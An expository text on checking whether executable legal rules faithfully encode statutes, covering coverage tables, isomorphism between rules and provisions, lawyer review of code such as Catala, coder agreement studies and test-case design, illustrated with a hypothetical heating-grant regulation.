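Coverage is the share of relevant provisions that the rules represent, which here is 5/5. A reviewer has to decide which provisions are relevant. An act's title needs no rule, so it isn't counted. But if the reviewer wrongly excludes a provision, that isn't counted either, so coverage can be 5/5 even when a relevant provision has no rule.

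Omissions also occur in established systems. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, mentions one in OpenFisca, an open-source platform for tax and benefit rules. Researchers found it when they re-encoded French family benefits in Catala, a programming language for legislation.

For the backward table, suppose the rule base contains two additions. R4 has a fourth condition, that the household's savings are at most £16,000, which a caseworker remembered from a different benefit. A new rule, R5, puts anyone with a war widow's pension in the eligible group, as an earlier version of the regulation did.

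| Part of the system | Provision behind it |
|---|---|
| R1 and R2 | 1(a) |
| R3 | 2 |
| R4, eligible group | 1(a) |
| R4, income | 1(b) |
| R4, not excluded | 2 |
| R4, savings | none |
| R5 | none since the repeal |
| "Income" means income before tax | none; the project lawyer's decision |
| Refusal when no rule applies | no express words |

The savings condition and R5 are errors, but the automatic checks would not detect them because, with refusal as the default, neither creates a gap or a contradiction. The last two rows are probably correct, but they need a recorded reason. For the refusal, the reason is needed because clause 1 uses "if", not "only if", to introduce the conditions for qualifying. Lawyers would almost certainly read it as "only if", but the conclusion that most unsuccessful claimants see is still an inference from the text.

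### The size of the unit

The savings condition is visible only because the table lists each of R4's conditions separately. A reviewer who traced whole rules would match R4 to clause 1 and miss the condition.

The same thing happens in the forward direction with the dropped exception, the version in which R3 has lost its "unless" and the system refuses Ruth. Suppose the whole grant is one section of a longer act:

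| One row for each | Rows | Rows with a rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| section | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| numbered clause | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| condition | 5 | 4 | 80% |

R3 still encodes something from clause 2, so the first two tables show full coverage. Official advice does not always call for enough detail to reveal the gap. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025), written for Australian federal agencies, recommends citing the source of every rule, "for example, the particular section or subsection of the Act". Clause 2 is equivalent to a subsection, so a table that cited sources at that level would not reveal the error in R3.

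Omissions within existing rules can be more common than missing rules. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, a 2026 paper on rules that a language model wrote from health insurance policies, 73.5 per cent of the wrong results came from rules that fired but lacked a relevant attribute. In the other 26.5 per cent, no rule fired because the model had not written enough of them. A table that records only whether each provision has a rule could reveal at most this second group of errors.

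Finer rows reveal a missing condition only if someone lists that condition. An engineer who overlooked the "unless" while encoding clause 2 may overlook it again while listing the conditions, and the table will then show 4/4. It is safer for a second person to divide the text without looking at the rules.

Coverage is also a poor guide to harm. Leaving out R1 and dropping the exception both give coverage of 4/5, and in each case the system answers 3 of the 32 combinations of facts wrongly. But without R1, the system refuses every pensioner who does not receive a disability allowance, whereas dropping the exception affects only people in care homes who have kept their own home. High coverage also does not show that the rules are right, which is why *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) evaluates the tools' coverage of the act's articles separately from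 their legal alignment.

### Rules in the shape of the statute

Tracing is easy for the heating grant because R1 to R4 follow the order and divisions of the text. Researchers in law and computing call this correspondence isomorphism. The best-known case for it is by Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*. They start from five conditions that Jorgen Karpf had proposed in 1989:

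1. The rule base represents each legal source separately.
2. It preserves the structure of each source.
3. It preserves the references and connections between sources.
4. It keeps the law apart from everything else, such as the handling of users' queries and facts.
5. If the law includes procedure, the whole system works in the order that the procedural rules lay down.

Bench-Capon and Coenen do not insist on the fifth, because it concerns how the program runs as well as how it represents the law. Above all, they require every item in the rule base to derive from one self-contained unit of the source. One provision may become several rules, as clause 1(a) becomes R1 and R2, but a rule must never combine several provisions.

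*The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992) shows what can go wrong when rules don't match provisions. Section 39 of the UK Social Security Act gave a pension to people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948, and section 27 set that age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An experienced official at the time might have allowed claims from men aged 108 and women aged over 103. This rule picks out the right people, but neither number is in the act, and somebody would have to change both every July. Using dates of birth instead (before 5 July 1883 for men and 5 July 1888 for women) avoids the yearly change. But if Parliament amended section 27, a maintainer looking for the rule that defines pensionable age still would not find one.

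Developers still merge provisions. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes software that extracts rules from policy documents and keeps a record for each clause. The software extracted two duties from Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act, one to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and another to explain in the processing records why sensitive data were necessary. It then merged them into one rule on the ground that both express the same obligation. But the duties come from separate points, (a) and (f), and a provider could complete the verification and still omit the explanation from its records.

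### What the correspondence is good for

Matching rules to provisions makes validation easier, because a lawyer can check one rule against the provision it represents without reading the rest of the rule base. Bench-Capon and Coenen add that the lawyer must be able to trust that the rule is meant to cover that provision completely. Otherwise an exception missing from the rule might be in another one, and the lawyer would have to search for it. The structure of the legal text also helps with designing test cases, since it indicates which parts of the rule base each case should exercise.

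The second benefit is easier maintenance, because a change to one provision should lead to a change in one small group of rules. Bench-Capon and Coenen worked on a system for injury claims against British Coal, the state mining company. British Coal estimated that court judgments, new regulations, technical instructions, policy decisions and other changes could add up to about 100 alterations a year.

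The evidence that isomorphism delivers these benefits was thin. Three developers, two of whom had never built a legal system before, produced the British Coal pilot in six person-months and combined their separate parts without trouble, but Bench-Capon and Coenen acknowledged that "a single case cannot be a proof" and called for experiments. By 2009, in *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon and Gordon considered the engineering advantages "clear and proven". They noted that a successful company, originally called Softlaw and by then part of Oracle, had built its method on a similar idea.

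### Objections

Marek Sergot, who helped write the British Nationality Act program, objected that legislation is often a mess. After years of amendments, its structure may no longer reflect the problem it deals with, and rules that copy the structure will be equally confusing. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that the legislature will keep amending the original text, so an engineer who has tidied it must reinterpret the law at each amendment, and lawyers lose the layout they know. This is a good answer for maintainers and reviewers, but it does less for a claimant who has never seen the act.

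Isomorphic rules can also be slower to run and harder to read. The official's rule about dates of birth takes one line, while the faithful version needs a definition, a calculation and a reference from one rule to another. On speed, Bench-Capon and Coenen cite the software designer Michael Jackson, who advised programmers not to optimise, and experts not to optimise yet. They recommend keeping an intermediate version that matches the text and having a program translate it into the form that runs fastest. They accept that this takes more work, which a small or short-lived system may not justify.

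A harder problem is that provisions depend on each other. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports an encoding of Article 6 of the EU's data protection regulation, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data. The paper maps the article's explicit links to other provisions and concludes that analysing the article requires considering them too. A definition can be encoded once and referred to wherever the law uses the term, but exceptions are harder to handle.

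Bench-Capon and Gordon studied a rule and its exceptions in a small piece of German family law. The general rule is that relatives in direct line, such as parents and children, must support each other. Three further sections of the civil code remove the duty if the relative is not needy, if the person asked cannot afford to help, or if the relative's own immoral behaviour caused the need. A different act removes it if paying would cause undue hardship, for instance to a woman whose father abused her as a child. A table that listed only the civil code would show all four provisions covered, but the system would wrongly conclude that she must pay.

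They encoded these five provisions in four ways. One version put everything into a single rule, so it was not isomorphic. The other three had one rule per provision but did not all behave the same way. For example, Max is in direct line to Gertrude, who is needy, but he cannot afford to support her. In the version where each exception is a rule concluding that there is no duty, the system produces arguments on both sides and can establish neither that Max must pay nor that he need not. In another version, each exception switches off the general rule, so the argument that Max must pay fails. The legal experts on the project preferred this version, although the statute never states that one section switches off another and readers have to infer it from the order of the sections.

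The clash in the heating grant is the same problem. The two separate rules in the faulty rule base follow the text more literally than R3 and R4 do, and all five conditions have a rule, so coverage is 5/5. The table needs a sixth row for the relation between the clauses, "clause 2 overrides clause 1", to expose the fault. The last condition of R4 fills that row in the correct rule base, but the row is empty in the faulty one, so coverage there falls to 5/6.

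### Keeping the text beside the rule

DataLex is a development environment from the Australasian Legal Information Institute (AustLII), a free online law library. It builds the links between rules and provisions into the program. According to Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, developers write the rules in a language close to English, usually one rule for each provision. When the system mentions a section or a court decision, it automatically links the reference to the text on AustLII. Lawyers can write and audit the rules themselves, and Mowbray and colleagues regard auditing by outside experts as the main purpose of traceability.

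They also recommend giving the numbered parts of a section their own place in the rules. Their example is section 114 of Australia's Patents Act, which applies only if paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) all apply. The heating grant would look like this in the notation used here:

```
clause 1 applies to x
  if clause 1(a) applies to x
  and clause 1(b) applies to x

clause 1(a) applies to x
  if x is aged 65 or over
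  or x receives a disability allowance

clause 1(b) applies to x
  if the income of x's household is at most £20,000 a year
```

This layout makes it much less likely that someone will misread the grouping and apply the income limit only to disabled claimants, because the "or" appears only in the rule for paragraph (a) and nobody has to remember the brackets. DataLex can also run legislation directly if drafters put formal connectors such as "and:" and "or:" between single propositions. The law itself would then settle the grouping, but only for provisions drafted or rewritten that way.

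### Correct citation, wrong rule

If the engineer misreads the grouping, a table of citations will not reveal it. One faulty rule encodes the age condition from clause 1(a), and the other encodes the allowance from clause 1(a) and the income limit from clause 1(b). Both keep the care-home exclusion from clause 2, so all five rows of the table are filled. The table also misses the boundary error, because "less than £20,000" is cited to clause 1(b) just as "at most £20,000" would be. It misses the misworded question about "your income" too, unless the reviewer also traces the wording on the screen. A reviewer can split the text until "does not exceed" has its own row, but that amounts to a legal reading of each phrase.

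Bench-Capon and Coenen's example of one provision becoming several rules is ambiguous. In it, someone counts as P exactly when "he is Q or R and S". They read this as making Q alone enough, so they write one rule for Q and another for R with S. An engineer who read it as requiring S in both cases would also write two rules, one for Q with S and one for R with S. Either way, both rules trace to the same subsection.

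In their work for British Coal, the tools kept links in both directions between the Mines and Quarries Act, the developers' notes and the final rules. Section 86 requires all buildings on the surface of a mine to be safe. Under the rule labelled "Section86", a manager complies with the act if a building in their charge is safe and either is not a workplace or meets the workplace requirements. The workplace conditions come from section 87, so the label is accurate only for part of the rule. The rule also covers one building at a time. If a manager is responsible for two buildings that are not workplaces, one safe and one unsafe, the compiled clauses imply both that the manager complies and that the manager does not. This may not have mattered if officials assessed one building per claim, but anyone following the links would reach the right section and see nothing wrong.

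*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) instead compares encodings by the decisions they lead to. Language models write several sets of rules from the same EU provision, and when the sets disagree, the method turns the disagreement into a concrete case for a human reader. The sets could disagree even if they all cited the provision correctly.

### Deciding which sources count

Coverage is always measured against a list of sources that somebody drew up. For the heating grant, that list might include only the regulation, or it might also include the agency's guidance to caseworkers and court decisions on when someone "intends to return" home.

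Bench-Capon and Coenen allow the rules to follow a manual instead of the legislation if users know the subject through the manual, as UK social security officials often did. The drawback is that nobody can update the rules until the manual has been revised. The Commonwealth Ombudsman takes the stricter view that legislation prevails over policy, so an agency that works from policy documents has to check them against the act, partly because they may be out of date. A rule base can cover a manual completely even though the manual no longer matches the law.

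Other researchers doubted that an isomorphic system could include the expertise needed to interpret vague terms. Bench-Capon and Coenen answered that, in the areas they had in mind, this expertise already exists as written guidance, which engineers can encode in separate rules. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey whom Mowbray and colleagues quote, would leave case law out of an official encoding and let whoever builds a service on top of it add the court decisions. This keeps the official version easy to trace but leaves the service's builder responsible for a second list.

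Choosing the sources is a legal decision, so it should not fall to the knowledge engineer by default. Interoperable Europe's *Rules as Code* (2025), published on a European Commission website, recommends keeping the legal and policy owners of a rule accountable for decisions about compliance. It also notes that information about how and why a rule was created is often missing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman wants agencies to use their formal governance process to settle any inconsistency they discover between legislation, policy and practice, with the legislation as the standard.

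Bae's study of South Korean law measures the effect of omitting one provision. Whether a company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise depends on an act, a decree, the decree's annexes and the transitional provisions printed after amendments. One transitional provision, from 2014, let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018. A reviewer who listed only the act, the decree and the annexes could miss it and still report full coverage. When Bae added the provision to the rules, their agreement with the status that companies had declared in their annual reports rose from 83–86 per cent to 89–90 per cent. The official text of the decree still includes the expired provision, so a rule that wrongly continued to apply it would still match a provision in the text.

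## Legal experts reading the rules

A rule can cite the right provision and still misstate it. Checking for this requires understanding both the law and the rule, and few people do. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, points out that only lawyers have the knowledge to judge the translation, and only the programmer knows precisely what the code does. Most projects address this with test cases, which suit lawyers because they are used to applying the law to particular facts. But a lawyer who sees only the answers has to guess what might go wrong inside the program, so Merigoux recommends that lawyers also review the rules themselves.

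Legal training does not teach this way of thinking. Suffolk LIT Lab's *Representing Law as Code*, a guide from an American law school, notes that lawyers learn to apply law to one set of facts, whereas a rule has to work for all possible facts. A lawyer who reads the heating-grant rules with only Ruth in mind has checked one of their 32 combinations.

### Making rules readable

One approach is to write the rules in a controlled language, a restricted form of ordinary language in which each sentence pattern has one fixed meaning for the computer. RegelSpraak, the Dutch tax administration's language, works this way. R3 might become:

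> Clause 2 excludes anyone who has lived in a care home for more than 28 days, unless they keep a home to which they intend to return.

The expert can compare this sentence with the statute word by word without knowing how to program. The danger is that it reads like ordinary English, but the program interprets it by its own conventions. If Ruth leaves the question about her flat blank, a program that treats as false anything it cannot prove will exclude her. A lawyer approving the sentence is probably thinking about whether Ruth keeps a home, and may not consider what happens if she doesn't answer. Reviewers therefore need a short list of such conventions beside the rules.

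With diagrams and tables, experts follow paths instead of reading sentences. A full decision table shows a missing combination as an empty row, but a flowchart can hide one because a path that ends too early looks the same as a finished one. In the bankruptcy study by Escher and colleagues, a law student drew a flowchart that ended as soon as the user reported a debt from fraud, so it never reached the questions about family support or student loans.

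Competency questions are general questions that a rule base must be able to answer. For the heating grant, they might include "Whose income counts towards the household's?" and "Does a return to the care home restart the 28 days?" The expert answers them from the law, and the engineer checks whether the rules lead to the same answers. Unlike test cases, the questions do not involve a particular claimant. The expert can write them before seeing any rules, so they can expose a missing rule, but only if somebody thinks to ask about it.

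### Writing the rules in pairs

The third method involves the legal expert while the programmer is still writing the code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed *Catala*, a language for encoding statutes, around this method. They had interviewed lawyers and programmers in a French administration, where the legal department writes a detailed specification in ordinary language and the programmers encode it, often without looking at the statute. The specifications were often ambiguous or insufficient, and the programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers.

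In a Catala file, the code for each article sits next to its text. The language handles exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, in the way that statutes do. In the notation used here, clause 2 of the heating grant would look roughly like this:

The text of clause 2 is "A person who has lived in a care home for more than 28 days does not qualify, unless they keep a home to which they intend to return."

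Clause 2, code   exception to clause 1:
                   x does not qualify
                     if x has lived in a care home
                        for more than 28 days
                 exception to that exception:
                   x keeps a home to which x intends to return
```

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko do not expect lawyers to write Catala, but they want them to be able to read it. The programmer types while the lawyer observes and reviews. According to Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, Huttner, a lawyer, developed the language's vocabulary so that lawyers could read it.

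Pair programming is demanding for the expert, who has to settle every situation that could arise before the pair can move on. The team tried it on Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which exempts some of the profit from selling a home. A lawyer on the project considered it one of the hardest sections of the tax code. Four two-hour sessions with specialist lawyers covered about 15 per cent of the section. At that rate, the whole section would take about 53 hours, although the team expected the rest to be easier because the most complicated exceptions come early.

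The slow pace raises questions that people miss in an ordinary reading. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that Protzenko and the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky spent hours debating one fine point in a text that she teaches every year. "Gosh, I thought I knew this text well," she said. The drawback of pairing is that the lawyer has helped choose every interpretation in the code, so a mistaken one will look right to them. A different lawyer should therefore do the final review.

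### Eighteen law students and a reversed sign

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko also tested whether lawyers can review Catala code that they did not help write. Eighteen students on a French master's course in intellectual property and digital law, none of whom had programmed before, joined a two-hour video conference. After a 30-minute presentation about the project and a 15-minute briefing on the opening of Section 121, they received the code for that passage. They read the code for ten minutes and answered a questionnaire, then questioned the researchers for 15 minutes and answered the questionnaire again. The last question was whether they could certify that the code does exactly what the law requires "and nothing more".

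The researchers had planted an error by replacing a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to". This would limit the heating grant to households with £20,000 or more. On the second questionnaire, seven students said they could certify the code, and two of them had spotted the error.

Two of the seven students found the fault after a two-hour crash course, which the researchers considered very encouraging. The other five were ready to certify a rule that did the opposite of what the law requires. The students' confidence rose after the question session, which helped them understand the code in general but did not lead most of them to the fault. They were beginners reading foreign tax law, and the researchers describe the study as less than rigorous, so it gives no error rate for experienced reviewers. It does show that readers can feel sure of a rule without having checked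 each sign in it.

### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, measured how much legally trained people differ when they encode the same provisions independently. The three participants were research assistants who had already worked together on encoding Australian legislation. Over two weeks in late 2020, each spent up to seven and a half hours a week encoding sections of Australia's Copyright Act 1968. They wrote in Turnip, a language in which rules can mark an action as obligatory, permitted, prohibited or exempt, and can override other rules. They encoded only the text of the sections, not the court decisions on them.

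In the first week, the three participants encoded sections 40, 41, 41A and 42 without contacting each other. These sections allow "fair dealing" with a protected work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. In the second week, they encoded sections 31, 32 and 36, which set out what copyright covers, which works have it and what infringes it. Before starting, they met for two hours and drew up a shared list of terms. A term in Turnip is usually a statement that is either true or false, such as "the use is for research or study". Each participant then worked alone and could consult the list but not change it.

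For each pair of coders, a program counted the terms that both had used and divided this by the average number of terms per coder. It did the same for whole rules. The team then tidied the files by hand. They made the names follow the project's conventions, removed words such as "the", put verbs in the present tense and, where possible, repaired rules that would not run. They ran the comparison again, with these average results:

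| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no contact | Week 2, after agreeing terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Witt and colleagues call the tidying and comparison "coding validation", although it checks only whether the code follows the rules of the language and the project's conventions, which is closer to what engineers call verification. Their introduction credits validation with the rise from 4.27 to 57.64 per cent, but both figures come from before the tidying. That rise followed both the meeting about terms and a change of provisions, and the second set of provisions may have been easier to encode in the same way. The effect of tidying appears within each week, for example in the rise from 57.64 to 84.86 per cent.

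Much of the remaining difference was a matter of style. One coder used a single term for "research or study" where another used eight finer ones. Two coders also dealt differently with section 31(1)(c), which gives the owner of certain works, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent out recordings of them. Simplified, their rules were:

```
Coder 1   the owner has the exclusive right
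            if copyright exists in the work
            and the work is not a computer program

Coder 2   A   the owner has the exclusive right
                if the work is of the listed kind
          B   the owner does not have the exclusive right
                if the work is a computer program
          B overrides A
```

Witt and colleagues accept both encodings as technically sound and find the shorter one more straightforward. But the two can give different results when a fact is missing. In the logic behind Turnip, a rule applies only if all its conditions have been established. If nobody has recorded whether the work is a computer program, coder 1's rule gives no answer, while coder 2's rules give the owner the right. A reviewer comparing the rules with the section might well approve both.

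The similarity score does not distinguish differences like this one from differences in spelling. It also does not measure accuracy, since three coders who made the same mistake would score 100 per cent. Witt and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for judging the encodings and that three participants are too few to support general conclusions.

### Legal alignment

Tidied code that runs can still be wrong in law, and tidying can even introduce an error if someone changes a rule's structure to fit a convention and alters its meaning. Witt and colleagues therefore add a separate step, which they call legal alignment. It follows the way Australian courts interpret statutes:

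1. Read the provision and identify its key terms.
2. Read it in the context of the whole act, including definitions, and consult permitted outside material such as court decisions.
3. Consider Parliament's purpose.
4. If the meaning is still unclear, apply the courts' traditional presumptions about how to read statutes.
5. Return to the text and write the rules.
6. Test the rules against cases, starting as early as possible.

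Simple provisions need only some of these steps. For "research or study", the outside material mattered because an Australian court had, in one decision, considered separately whether an activity was research and whether it was study. This supports the coder who kept the two terms separate over the one who merged them.

Other difficulties were harder to settle. Section 42 requires "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work, and whether an acknowledgment is sufficient depends on facts that nobody knows in advance. Section 36(1A) uses "includes" to introduce its list of matters to consider when deciding whether someone authorised an infringement, so a rule that treats the list as complete is wrong. Section 31 refers back to "the first-mentioned work", and the reader has to figure out which work that is. Many sections depend on definitions elsewhere in the act, and section 43 also involves two other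 acts. For vague terms, the coders put an asterisk in the description to show that a person has to decide.

Witt and colleagues chose the word "alignment" because in Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means, and the courts do not give advice in advance. The team ran only preliminary tests against selected court decisions, so the experiment does not show how many of the coders' rules were legally correct.

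### When the lawyer does not look at the code

Alignment requires someone with legal training to examine the rules. Escher and colleagues' study shows how easily this fails to happen, even when a team includes such a person. Only one of the six teams that paired a law student with a programmer built a correct tool, barely better than the rate for programmers working alone.

The law students spent a median of 31 minutes on online research, compared with seven for the programmers, and five of the six used professional legal databases. But in half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the tool. One told a partner who was looking for bugs, "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that." On another team, a test revealed an error. The programmer tried slightly different inputs, saw no error and declared the problem solved, and the law student agreed to submit the tool.

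In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked what each program file did, read passages from court decisions aloud, and wrote the final instructions as explicit "if" and "else" branches. This is consistent with the argument for pair programming, but one team is not enough to prove it.

In a survey afterwards, all six law students refused to let court clerks use their tool to decide cases, while 15 of the 19 programmers agreed. Yet four of the law students would have put their tool on a public advice website, and at least three of those four had helped build a tool that gave wrong or incomplete advice.

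### The rule that is not on the page

Even a careful reviewer mostly judges the rules in front of them. Suppose the engineer forgets clause 2 of the heating grant, so R3 is missing and R4 no longer refers to an exclusion. An expert who checks the remaining rules against clause 1 will find them all correct, and Dora, who gave up her house a year ago and lives in a care home, will receive the grant.

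The copyright experiment contains a real example. Section 40(2) lists five matters to consider when deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Witt and colleagues print the three coders' rules for it to show that one coder failed to mark the matters as obligatory, although the act uses "shall". A less obvious difference is that only one of the printed rules includes the fifth matter, which is how much of the work someone has copied and how substantial that part is. A second coder labelled the rule "a to e", and it does list five items, but only because the coder split the first matter, "purpose and character", in two. Unless the missing matter is in some other rule, two of the three legally trained coders left it out, and a reviewer who counted the items in the second coder's rule would find nothing wrong.

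Rating a sample of a system's output has the same blind spot. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) evaluates TERE4AI, a tool that uses a language model to write requirements for a particular AI system, each citing duties in the EU AI Act. The tool produced 250 requirements for two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. Five AI ethics experts, none of them a lawyer, rated a random sample of 37, drawn only from the requirements for Articles 9 to 15.

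The experts scored the 37 requirements from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and clarity. On correctness and completeness, the majority gave all 37 a score of 4 or 5. This is some evidence that serious faults are rare in the text the tool writes for those articles, as far as experts without legal training can judge, but the sample is small. If 8 per cent of the tool's requirements were faulty and the experts recognised every fault, a sample of 37 would still contain no faulty requirements about one time in twenty (0.92³⁷ ≈ 0.05).

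The ratings provide almost no evidence about omissions. "Completeness" meant that a requirement covered the duties it cited, and Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues state that nobody rated whether duties were missing. If the tool had overlooked a whole article, there would have been no requirement for that article to sample. The experts also did not rate whether the tool had missed facts in a system's documentation. It proposed 15 facts in total and the majority accepted all of them, but of the 44 facts it looks for, 38 remained unknown for one system and 39 for the other.

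To look for omissions, a reviewer has to start from the law. One way is to sample the statute's provisions instead of the rules, and ask the expert to find the rules for each one. Another is for reviewers to encode the law themselves first, which is how Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko found the omission in OpenFisca. They compared the results of their French family-benefits program with those of the official simulator and found no discrepancy. Then they read OpenFisca's code and, because they had just encoded the provisions themselves, noticed that it lacked an exception to the income cap for families with one child in overseas territories.

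### Terms with no single correct encoding

For some provisions, a reviewer has no single right rule to compare the system's rule with. Merigoux distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity in legal texts. Some ambiguities are grammatical, such as unclear combinations of "and" and "or", and some are structural, as when two articles give different amounts for the same thing. Clarifying the intended meaning can resolve both. The third kind is conceptual and arises where the law deliberately leaves a term open. In court, people can argue for their own reading of such a term. Merigoux compares the user of an expert system to a defendant who may use only the prosecutor's interpretations, because the system's designer has already fixed the interpretations in the code.

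A reasonable attempt to encode an open-textured term can produce a rule that differs from the law, as happened with the law students in Escher and colleagues' study. Courts use two tests for whether repaying a student loan would cause "undue hardship". Three of the six mixed teams encoded only the stricter one, and a law student explained that it was "much more specific". Many of the law students also replaced that test's phrase "minimal standard of living" with the official poverty line, which a program can check. But courts have cancelled the loans of people above that line. A reviewer could recognise the poverty line as a workable approximation but could not certify it as the meaning of the phrase.

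Discretion raises a different problem, because the law leaves the decision to a particular person. Suppose the heating grant had a third clause under which the agency "may disregard a stay in a care home if it would be unfair not to". Rules that ignore this clause remove a possible remedy, and rules that turn it into a fixed test, such as disregarding stays under 60 days, replace the agency's judgement. A better rule prompts an official to make the decision and then treats it as one of the facts. The copyright coders did something similar when they marked the five matters in section 40(2) as obligations to consider, so that their rules require the assessment without fixing its result. For such provisions, the expert should check who decides and what they have to consider, rather than whether the answer is correct.

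### One reviewer or several

If three reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of missing a fault, all three will miss it one time in eight. But if all three learned the same mistaken reading of the provision, three reviews are no better than one. Likewise, a reviewer who shares the encoder's mistaken reading will not catch the error, because the rule will look correct to both.

A majority vote is a poor way to look for silent errors, since the one reviewer who notices a fault may be outvoted. In the TERE4AI study, one expert gave two requirements a correctness score of 2 because the word "must" created "an obligation not stated" in the act. Another gave both a 5, and the majority counted them as correct. The main results leave out a sixth expert, who rated only some of the requirements, under a rule that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues set after the experts had returned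 their answers. This expert found 9 of 17 requirements unclear, while none of the others found more than one of the same 17 unclear. Including these scores would not have changed any majority verdict. It is safer to investigate every objection, even though some will be false alarms.

Reviewers with different jobs are likely to notice different things. The drafter knows what each phrase was meant to do, but may read that intention into words that do not express it, and may know only part of the relevant law. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of French housing benefits, describes researchers who could not get the official code, rebuilt the calculation themselves and met the officials who write the housing law. They found that the administration lacked an overview of the whole area and that errors in the published texts were normal. They also identified unnoticed choices that programmers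 had made through imprecision, simplification and leaving things invisible.

The caseworker knows which situations occur in practice, such as claimants moving between hospital and a care home, but may mistake office habits for law, as with the savings limit that a caseworker remembered from a different benefit. The claimant's adviser sees the people the system refuses and has a professional reason to look for the more generous reading. If a rule for "undue hardship" becomes stricter than the courts' interpretation, the adviser is the most likely of the three to object.

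Witt and colleagues would ideally include drafters, policy analysts, judges, service providers and citizens as well as lawyers and programmers. The evidence for choosing among these groups is weak, though. Witt and colleagues used research assistants as coders, Escher and colleagues recruited students and recent graduates, and the TERE4AI experts all came from universities. The sixth TERE4AI expert, who found it hard to assess requirements in isolation, suggested a group discussion among governance, legal and engineering specialists.

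### When experts disagree

Expert review is useful even when experts disagree, because their disagreements show where the law is unclear or where the encoder has made a choice that nobody noticed. In the TERE4AI study, at least one expert marked six requirements as not specific to the system, and all six rested on provisions that give an option or apply only under a stated condition. Two of these six also received the low scores for "must". The disagreement revealed a weakness in the tool, which selects the relevant articles but does not check whether each duty in them applies.

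The experts also disagreed about the medical scanning tool. Three considered it high-risk under the act, one considered it prohibited, and one could not tell. Two commented that the documentation alone did not support the reason given for calling it high-risk. With these answers, a project team would know to ask a lawyer how the act classifies the tool before writing more rules.

Disagreement is useful only if it concerns the law. In the copyright experiment, similarity between the coders started at 4 per cent largely because they had named things differently, and a lawyer investigating every difference would have spent most of the time on names. The averages in the TERE4AI study were uninformative because the experts mostly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was slightly below zero for correctness and completeness,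 but any two experts were on the same side of the line between high and low scores more than 90 per cent of the time. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, so alpha mostly reflected whether an expert tended to give 4s or 5s. The useful information was in the individual low scores and the written reasons.

Discussion works best after people have formed their own views. In Escher and colleagues' study, pairs of programmers who divided up the legal research accepted whatever their partner reported, while pairs who did the research together challenged each other. One of the latter pairs corrected the belief that a "debtor" is someone to whom others owe money. In the only programmer team that built a correct tool, one partner thought the provisions on different debts depended on each other. The other looked up the statute, found an explanation from a consumer law centre and argued the point until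 they agreed. If both had started with the same misreading, they would have had no disagreement to prompt this check.

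## Testing with cases that experts have answered

A test case consists of the facts of one person's situation and a reference answer, which the testers treat as correct. They enter the facts and compare the system's answer with the reference answer. This lets lawyers judge an outcome rather than the wording of a rule. If the reference answer is that an applicant qualifies and the system refuses her, even someone who cannot read the rules can see that something is wrong. How much a set of cases reveals depends on which situations the testers include and on whether the reference answers are right.

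### Choosing the cases

Testers can take real cases from the files or invent new ones. Real cases reflect the problems that people have, as Preece notes, and usually come with an accepted answer, but unusual situations may be missing. Invented cases can cover those, although an expert has to check that they are realistic and answer them. Preece recommends using both. In past benefit cases, the old decision may also be wrong. If caseworkers have been applying a savings limit that belongs to another benefit, their decisions will match those of a rule base that contains the same mistake.

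To cover the law systematically, testers divide the possible facts into classes that the law treats alike and take at least one case from each. For the heating grant, the five yes/no conditions give 32 combinations. A tester might use £14,000 for an income within the limit and £45,000 for one above it. The six faulty versions would then give these results:

| Faulty version | Wrong answers in the 32 cases | Case needed to expose the fault |
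|---|---|---|
| Boundary error | 0 | household income of exactly £20,000 |
| Dropped exception | 3 | already included |
| Misread grouping | 6 | already included |
| Clash | 3 | already included |
| Outdated amount | 0 | household income between £20,000 and £22,000 |
| Misworded question | 0 | a couple's details, entered through the screen |

The clash causes three wrong awards if the program tries the award rule first. Testing reveals the wrong answers in the table only if the reference answers are right.

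The tests miss the boundary error because the faulty system handles both £14,000 and £45,000 correctly. Preece describes a more careful way to form the classes, by dividing the inputs once according to the requirements and once according to the program's behaviour, then combining the two divisions. The statute groups £20,000 with lower incomes, while the faulty program groups it with higher ones, so combining the divisions produces an extra class that contains only £20,000. Testing this income with every combination of the other four conditions adds 16 cases. The faulty system refuses all nine in which the person should qualify.

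Preece also describes Miller's Generic Testing Method, which assumes that errors in rules are more often subtle (such as "less than" in place of "at most") than gross. For each numerical condition, it tests the exact value, the values just above and below it, and an extreme value in each direction. The heating grant compares three numbers (age, income and days in care) with fixed amounts and has two yes/no conditions, so the method produces 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 500 cases. Miller also proposed a lighter version with three values for each numerical condition, which would produce 108.

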